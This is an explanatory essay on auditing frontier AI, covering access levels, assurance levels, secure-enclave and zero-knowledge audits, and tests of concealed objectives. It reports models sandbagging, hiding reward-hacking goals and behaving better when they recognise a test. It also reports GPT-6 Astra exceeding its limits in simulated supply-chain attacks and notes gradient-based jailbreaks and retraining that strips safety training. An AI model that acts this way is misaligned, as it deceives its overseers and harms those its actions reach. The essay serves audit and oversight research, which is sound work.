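A tester who can only send requests to Larkmoor's chat model can count its harmful answers, but he can't tell whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests or a separate filter blocks them. The difference matters because a thief who copied the model could run it without the filter. To find out which it is, the tester would need Larkmoor to switch the filter off, show him its records or let him examine the model directly.

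With black-box access, an outsider sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each token or the reasoning it wrote before answering. With white-box access, the outsider can also examine the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), watch the values it computes while answering, and retrain a copy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built and runs the system. The table divides outside-the-box access into training records and evidence about people's decisions, because the two support different claims.

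| Access | A claim about Larkmoor the auditor can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The product gives harmful answers to at most one in 100 requests of a stated kind | Whether the model or a filter stopped the rest; failures that no test request triggers |
| Gray-box | The model's probability of giving one particular forbidden answer to one prompt is below one in a million | What the model could do after retraining |
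| White-box | The model has lost its knowledge of weapons, and a little retraining does not bring it back | Which data and decisions produced the model |
| Training records | Larkmoor removed weapons manuals from the training data | How the finished model behaves; training runs missing from the records |
| Staff and governance records | An executive signed every evaluation before release | Whether the evaluation was any good; whatever staff hide or don't know |

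More technical access is not always better. The auditor who checked the dates of Larkmoor's twelve releases needed server logs and interviews, and access to the model weights would not have helped her.

People also use the labels "black-box" and "gray-box" loosely. Brundage and colleagues classify token probabilities and written reasoning as gray-box in their glossary, but they describe their lowest proposed level of audit as black-box even though it includes both. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor could use.

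### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, relied on queries and a few documents. They first object that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. A random sample will probably miss a rare phrasing that always defeats the safeguards.

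An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently for a prompt that draws out a harmful answer. She can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would change the output, and use it to adjust the prompt step by step towards that answer. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways to do it. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by finding prompts this way on an open model and then using them on the closed ones.

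Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them often remains, and retraining on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo the safety training. An auditor who retrains a copy of Larkmoor's model this way can find out whether the company removed the knowledge or only trained the model to refuse.

Casper and colleagues also hope that auditors can use a model's internals to show that a fault is absent. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. Showing that the values the model computes internally contain no trace of the user's politics would be stronger evidence that it can't make this adjustment. The researchers admit that the methods for reading these values are imperfect. Several of them worked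 at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from deeper access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. Queries test the system itself, while documents alone give the auditor no direct evidence of what it does. The same queries also work on models with different designs, and allowing them is less risky for the developer than sharing weights. These are good reasons for insisting on black-box access, but not for settling for it alone. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that is too strong because a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

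Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators still had only black-box access, usually on the same terms as ordinary users. A few government institutes had tried broader access, including to models' written reasoning and to internal documents.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or pursuing a high score in training instead of what the score was supposed to measure, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found the objective. It also cites another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models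 that deliberately underperformed.

The result shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to establish which tools work best. The organisers also can't repeat the game with the same people, who now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models to audit and replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start each audit afresh.

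Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising everything Anthropic researchers show it. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent questions a model, tries its tools, and submits ten guesses, winning if any is right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

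The agent won 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. This tool lets the agent give the model raw text to continue, without the usual division into user and assistant, so the model may reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. A second AI model writes many varied openings for the model to continue. Two similar tools, also with automated prompts, reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. Without automated prompts, all three tools did slightly worse than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

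Tools for reading or altering the model's internals did less well. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points, partly because noisy results can mislead it. The largest gain from any tool was only 2.1 points on the hardest group, models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training.

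This result weakens the assumption that deeper access automatically produces better audits. It doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because the experiment left out retraining, gradient-based attacks and inspection of the training data, which are among their main reasons for wanting more access. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a human specialist might learn more from the same internal evidence. The best "black-box" tools require control over the raw text that enters the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. Real faults may be harder to find than the ones in this experiment, since the narrow training that produced them tends to leave clear traces.

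Larkmoor's auditor should budget for people and software as well as access. If she has the weights for three weeks but no working tools, she may learn less than someone who can send a million well-chosen prompts.

### A dangerous model in a guarded product

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave the model a security exercise in a simulation and limited which software it could attack. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra went outside those limits and completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

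Astra often asked for permission before acting. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who saw only the model's actions would have missed that reasoning.

AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. OpenAI designed these filters to block this kind of activity, so the 29.2 per cent figure applies to the model under test conditions, and customers can't infer from it how often the product would complete such an attack.

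Suppose, for illustration, that the filters stop 95 per cent of Astra's attacks, while an older set stops only half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The attack rates would then be about 1.5 per cent for Astra and 3.2 per cent for Sol, so the product with Astra would be safer even though Astra is the more dangerous model. A tester would have to run the same tasks with the filters on to learn the real rates.

The unfiltered result still matters because it suggests what could happen if the filters fail, somebody steals the weights, or a company runs the model internally with fewer restrictions. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks sandboxing (confining the model to a closed environment) and monitoring may also be necessary. AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation, since the model may have acted differently because it noticed the environment was not real.

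The results of a second set of tests need to be interpreted with the same care. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI said in December that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and a mistake in its router settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

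These results are strong evidence that the newer models are better at breaking into networks. But they don't show that a customer could make the released product do it, or that the model would succeed against a company whose staff were watching. AISI could measure the models' abilities directly because it had versions without the safeguards. An auditor assessing the released product needs the version with safeguards, and ideally both.

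### Sound findings that cover too little

Even a tester with access to both versions of a model has examined only that one model. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to make an "abstraction error", which is mistaking the safety of one part of a company for the safety of the whole.

An auditor can choose an unrepresentative model. Besides its public chatbot, Larkmoor might have old versions, research models, a preview for fifty customers, a version adapted for a bank, and an internal coding agent that can change the company's own software. The chatbot probably gets the most attention from the safety team. If the auditor examines only the chatbot and finds it well controlled, she learns very little about the coding agent.

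A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Larkmoor's model may refuse to write a complete program for breaking into a bank, but help with ten harmless-looking pieces in ten separate conversations. A user, or an agent running on the same model, can then combine them. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the overall risk low. The auditor therefore needs to test the complete system on complete tasks.

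In other cases the auditor examines the wrong security boundary. Larkmoor's public service may have careful login checks, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, while the weights sit on a research server that dozens of people can copy from. A thief who copies the weights can use the model without any of those safeguards. Testing the public service would not reveal this weakness, however many requests the tester sent. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

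Their remaining example concerns changes to a system's configuration after the audit.

To avoid these errors, they want the lead auditor to consider a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records can reveal what staff leave out. If Larkmoor's chips ran for ten million hours in a quarter and the projects on its list account for seven million, the auditor should ask about the other three million. The gap may be due to poor bookkeeping or a large model that nobody mentioned.

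Such a broad audit is expensive, and many customers have narrower questions. A bank that uses only its own version of Larkmoor's model may reasonably pay for an audit of that version. The report should then list what the auditor left out, so that readers don't mistake it for an assessment of the whole company.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At each level, auditors keep the access they had at the previous one and get more. The estimates of each level's readiness date from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that heavy investment starts soon.

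| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Possible already |
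| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records, samples of training logs; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
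| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separately chosen teams; tamper-evident records | Surprise inspections; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

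The paper's very rough estimate is that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 is meant for cases in which trusting the company would be too risky, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

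The important difference between levels is what the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1 she mostly believes what Larkmoor tells her. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself, but still assumes that her samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving her. At AAL-3 she assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is the only level at which she plans for a well-funded company that will cheat whenever it can.

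A company audited at a high level isn't necessarily safe, since an AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that Larkmoor's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not accept AAL-1 work as an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples of AAL-1 work.

The scale also fits legal audits awkwardly. An Illinois auditor who traces every release through server logs and interviews staff in several departments would be using AAL-2 evidence, but she might never query the model. If she described her work only as "AAL-2", readers could wrongly assume she had tested the model.

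### Why developers restrict access

Developers have serious reasons to refuse some requests for access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and gets a product that may have cost a fortune to train. Training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor who works for two competitors might carry ideas from one to the other. Privacy law can restrict who sees some datasets, and export controls may keep foreign auditors from seeing some information. Outside testers can also have security problems. On 1 October 2026, AISI posted an update on recent changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

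However, a company can use the same reasons to avoid embarrassment. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors access to a model while limiting the risk of leaks. A developer could let auditors analyse the model remotely, using software that runs their calculations on the weights without letting them copy the weights. Auditors could also develop their methods on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room at the company under a strict confidentiality contract. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already visit nuclear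 facilities, which are comparably sensitive. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

The remote arrangement is hard to secure. Sharing a small part of the weights may be harmless, but someone could reconstruct the model from certain other calculations that only seem harmless. The developer and the auditor would therefore need a way to settle disputes about individual requests.

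The auditor also needs to keep her test questions secret. If Larkmoor sees them, it can train the model to answer them, and she won't be able to use them again there or at another company. Both sides would therefore prefer an arrangement that hides the questions from Larkmoor and the weights from the auditor.

### Running a test inside a sealed computer

Secure hardware offers one such arrangement. Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype built using an enclave.

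At the start of an audit, the enclave signs a statement of which software it is running. Larkmoor and the auditor check the signature, then send in the encrypted model and test. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the overall result. It also signs a record linking that result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test, and the record goes into a public log. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.

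If Larkmoor also runs its service in an enclave, customers can later use the log to confirm that an answer came from the model the auditor tested. The enclave checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log and signs each answer. This prevents Larkmoor from submitting a cautious model for the audit and selling a different one.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard tests, with 500 prompts each, on a small Llama model. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processors and 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but by the paper's own prices that is the ratio between ordinary processors and the graphics chip. The enclave was also about 110 times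 slower than the graphics chip. The researchers expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times.

Model size is a harder problem to solve. The model had to be compressed to fit into the enclave, and the compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. The enclave can prove that the small version came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. At the time, secure graphics chips could not yet be combined to run one model, as the largest models require. Brundage and colleagues report a related trial by Anthropic, AISI and the software group OpenMined on Nvidia chips, though only with small systems that customers didn't use.

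Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware enclave, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on enclaves from several makers lets each reader choose which maker to trust. But it gives a thief more places to attack, and breaking one enclave is enough to expose the secrets.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It removes the need to trust a chip maker. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applies the technique to AI audits. Larkmoor would run an agreed calculation on its hidden weights and training data, such as counting the harmful answers to a set of questions, and publish the result with a proof. Anyone could later check the proof to confirm that Larkmoor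 had done the calculation honestly on that model and data.

The obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the computing needed to produce them. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) found that, even with powerful specialised hardware, they were far too inefficient for the largest language models, though researchers had made considerable progress with smaller ones. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still described them as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave.

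A correct proof can also mislead an auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can provably pass a test its developer has already seen and still fail on new questions of the same kind. An auditor should therefore make Larkmoor commit to one model before she draws the questions.

Neither technique improves a bad test. Larkmoor could obtain a flawless proof that its model passed a test of forty multiple-choice chemistry questions, and the public would learn nothing about how the model handles disguised requests for help with weapons. If the test covers only the model, the proof also leaves out the filters around it, the company's other models and the people who can bypass the release gate. The auditor learned about that bypass in an interview and could not have written a test for it beforehand because she didn't know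 it existed.

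## When a model or a company behaves differently under test

A test predicts a product's everyday behaviour only if the product behaves the same way under test. Larkmoor's model might detect a test and answer more carefully than it does for customers, or Larkmoor might recognise the auditor and give her a better product than its customers get. These problems have different remedies, so an auditor should consider them separately.

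"Evaluation awareness" is a model's recognition that it is being tested. "Sandbagging" is deliberate underperformance, usually on a test of a dangerous ability. A model can recognise a test and still behave the same way, so evaluation awareness doesn't by itself make a result wrong.

### How recognition distorts a failure rate

Suppose Larkmoor's model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of the weapons requests it doesn't recognise as tests. It recognises 90 per cent of the tester's requests as tests and always refuses those. It can fail only on the other 10 per cent, so the tester sees a failure rate of 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 per cent. In 2,000 requests he finds about four harmful answers instead of forty, and could wrongly certify that the model's failure rate is below 1 per cent.

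More tests would not help him, because 200,000 requests would give him a very precise estimate of 0.2 per cent, which would still be wrong.

If p is the true failure rate and r is the share of tests the model recognises, the tester observes a failure rate of p × (1 − r). The tester could divide by 1 − r to recover p, but only if r were known very accurately. An observed rate of 0.2 per cent means a true rate of 2 per cent if the model recognises 90 per cent of tests, and 20 per cent if it recognises 99 per cent.

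Sandbagging distorts ability tests in the same way. At the same recognition rate, a model that could break into 60 per cent of practice systems would score 6 per cent if it deliberately failed whenever it recognised a test.

### How often models recognise tests

One way to measure whether a model recognizes tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts of tests and real use, asking each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would affect anyone in the real world. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its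 predecessors.

These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts, because every model rated conversations written by Claude models more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found a much larger difference with GPT-5.2. In every group of traditional tests, the model classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

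But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so otherwise. Researchers can instead count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. In the same study, GPT-5.2 did so in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of alignment tests, which look for behaviour its developer did not intend, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Li and colleagues treat the rate of unprompted remarks as a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the rate under direct questioning as an upper bound. The true figure for GPT-5.2 could therefore be almost anything from 1 to 100 per cent, a range far too wide for the correction above.

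The UK AI Security Institute also counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. The lower figure may mean only that Opus wrote down its suspicions less often, since it was slightly better at identifying the tests when asked.

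Developers report similar measurements in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic found significantly more spoken evaluation awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the results, reports suspicion of being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

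### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence on whether models behave differently under test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but only modest effects on its behaviour.

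Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 may be different. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempts the model to take a forbidden shortcut, which it did in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also avoided almost all the shortcuts in a larger set of traps, yet exploited flaws in an ordinary coding test. The author calls this couple of days' work very tentative, and a model that responds to being told about a test may not notice one unprompted. Still, an auditor who used only the traps would have formed much too favourable a view of the model.

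Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

This may be because the models misjudged what the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning the right answer, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But if the pattern holds, an auditor can't assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured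 one, because she knows neither the direction nor the size of the error.

Some testers have responded by withholding assessments or results. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it decided not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour.

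### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game

The Institute organised a contest with the research group FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic to learn whether auditors can catch sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models, training two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password let the organisers confirm that these two models still had the abilities they were hiding. The other three were honest, so the game could also measure false alarms, which the earlier hidden-objective game could not. Some of the models also had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

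A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and each honest model no more than 50 per cent.

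| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught a different one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It wrongly accused all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. The percentages may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

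Yew was a small, ordinary model that the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team expected a large model to do better, so it took Yew's unintentional mistakes as deliberate. A real auditor could make the same error, since she has no independent way of knowing how capable a new model should be.

Training was the most useful tool. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a problem from a test and measured whether its score on the whole test rose. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking test, but later analysis showed it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training also raised Baobab's score on a science test by ten points, even though Baobab was not hiding any ability.

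Detecting sandbagging is therefore harder than removing it. An auditor who wants to measure the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities could train it on a few correct examples and use the higher score, without deciding whether the lower score was deliberate. She would need permission to train a copy, and someone would have to write correct examples for every dangerous task. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but was unreliable against selective sandbagging.

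The results come from one blue team and ten models, counting those in a simpler practice game, so they can't establish a general detection rate. Models trained to underperform may also be easier to restore than a model that sandbags to pursue its own goal. But a model that reasons openly about sandbagging would leave evidence that these models did not.

### Realistic tests and their limits

One countermeasure is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company, using ordinary tasks based on their own staff's use of Claude Code. They then showed models a simulated session beside a real one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance.

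When the task gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research, the simulation still seemed more like a test to them than real work did. The researchers think some of this is unavoidable, because such high-stakes tasks are rare in current use and look suspicious. They add that the suspicion may affect the test little if a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real life. They found no sabotage by the four models they tested, but warn that a model might attempt it only when confident it won't be caught.

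Realism can also reduce false alarms. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues, in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero after they made the environment more realistic and gave the model fewer nudges to misbehave. Since they changed both, realism may not account for the whole drop.

According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that a test environment realistic enough to convince one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

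### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid much of the problem by testing the new model on real conversations. They take customers' conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, delete everything after one of the customer's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate in real use. In these tests, the new model's signs of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

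They checked forecasts against what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. Among kinds of bad behaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. That comparison covers only the kinds of disallowed content that both methods measured. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change.

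The simulation's worst prediction was that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Like any random sample, the replayed conversations will also probably miss very rare disasters.

An outside auditor may not have access to a developer's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. This is accurate enough to compare how common different failures are, but not to certify that a rate is below a strict limit.

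Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and other programs. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of these programs. When a detector had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of cases. This rose to 49.5 per cent when the imitating model had copies of the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent. An auditor would need the company to provide all of that material and access.

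### Reading internal states

An auditor who can see a model's internal activity may not need to rely on its answers. She can use a probe, a simple statistical classifier that looks for a pattern in that activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. This shows that the models' activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use it.

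Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently during tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave in a test as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had trained the model to behave that way.

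In the sandbagging game, probes designed to detect deception gave consistently high readings for Cedar, which the blue team otherwise considered innocent. Those readings were accurate, but the probes also gave false alarms on Baobab's double negatives. The blue team could see what caused the false alarms but couldn't correct for them, and it didn't trust the probes enough to act on the warning about Cedar.

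### When the company recognises the auditor

A company can cause the same gap between tests and use even if its product has no awareness. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during tests but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, but their figures did not apply to normal driving. Researchers from West Virginia University helped expose the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

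The auditor has a similar problem if Larkmoor can distinguish her requests from its customers'. She can then certify only the answers to her own requests, no matter how many she sends. She needs to send some requests that look like ordinary traffic, or get direct access to records of what customers received.

An audit can also go wrong without any attempt at fraud. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, platforms delayed giving researchers promised data, or supplied data with errors that undermined published work.

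### What a black-box audit can pin down

In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang asked what an auditor can guarantee if the company may change its model after the audit, as long as the changed model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They call an audit manipulation-proof if no such change could move the true result far from the auditor's estimate. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which compares how often a system makes favourable decisions for different groups.

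Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from each of two groups. An auditor checks 50 decisions from each group and finds 25 approvals in both, so the approval rates look equal. If the bank can decide the other 900 applications however it likes, its final approval rate for either group could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent.

If the auditor knows that the bank approves everyone above a single cut-off on a 1,000-point credit score, she can find the cut-off with about ten questions by halving the range each time. She then knows every decision, and the bank can't change the decisions she didn't ask about without contradicting an answer it has already given. The bank's freedom to change those decisions depends on how many different models would fit the answers she has seen. Yan and Zhang worked out an optimal strategy for choosing the questions, and limits on how well any auditor could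 do.

Modern AI models are much more flexible than a single cut-off. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues studied models that make decisions from tables of data. They concluded that a company with a sufficiently flexible model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, and they recommended that regulators get deeper access or explore audits based on certificates. Their results concern fairness decisions and don't transfer exactly to harmful answers from a chatbot, but language models are even more flexible, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to audit.

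*Fairness Auditing* (2026) shows that an auditor would have to check nearly every case to prevent manipulation, because each case left out gives the company some room to change its behaviour. In the paper's experiments, though, the changes were much smaller than the theoretical worst case.

Sample size matters more when the company supplies the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) finds that a company can provide a sample that looks representative and fair even when the full data is unfair. It finds that a larger sample is the most effective way to limit this, and advises auditors to choose the sample themselves and keep the right to request more. New York's hiring audits were vulnerable on this point because auditors often struggled to get data from vendors.

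### Checking which model customers get

A test of Larkmoor's model, even one conducted honestly, doesn't help customers who receive a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. A provider might, deliberately or by accident, replace the advertised model with a smaller one, a retrained one, or a compressed version that is cheaper to run. A detector has to catch real substitutions without flagging honest providers.

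One method compares the service with a trusted copy of the advertised model. For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the service and many from the copy, scores them all numerically, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the two models are the same, the ranks will spread evenly over many prompts, so bunching indicates a difference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried this on a small Gemma model and a compressed version of it. The test consistently detected substitution more often than the alternatives, including when only some of the answers came from the compressed model.

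Partial substitution remains hard to detect. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 5 per cent of requests, the average difference is a twentieth of what full substitution would cause, so a test based on averages needs about 400 times as many answers to find it. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by calculating how likely the advertised model was to produce each answer.

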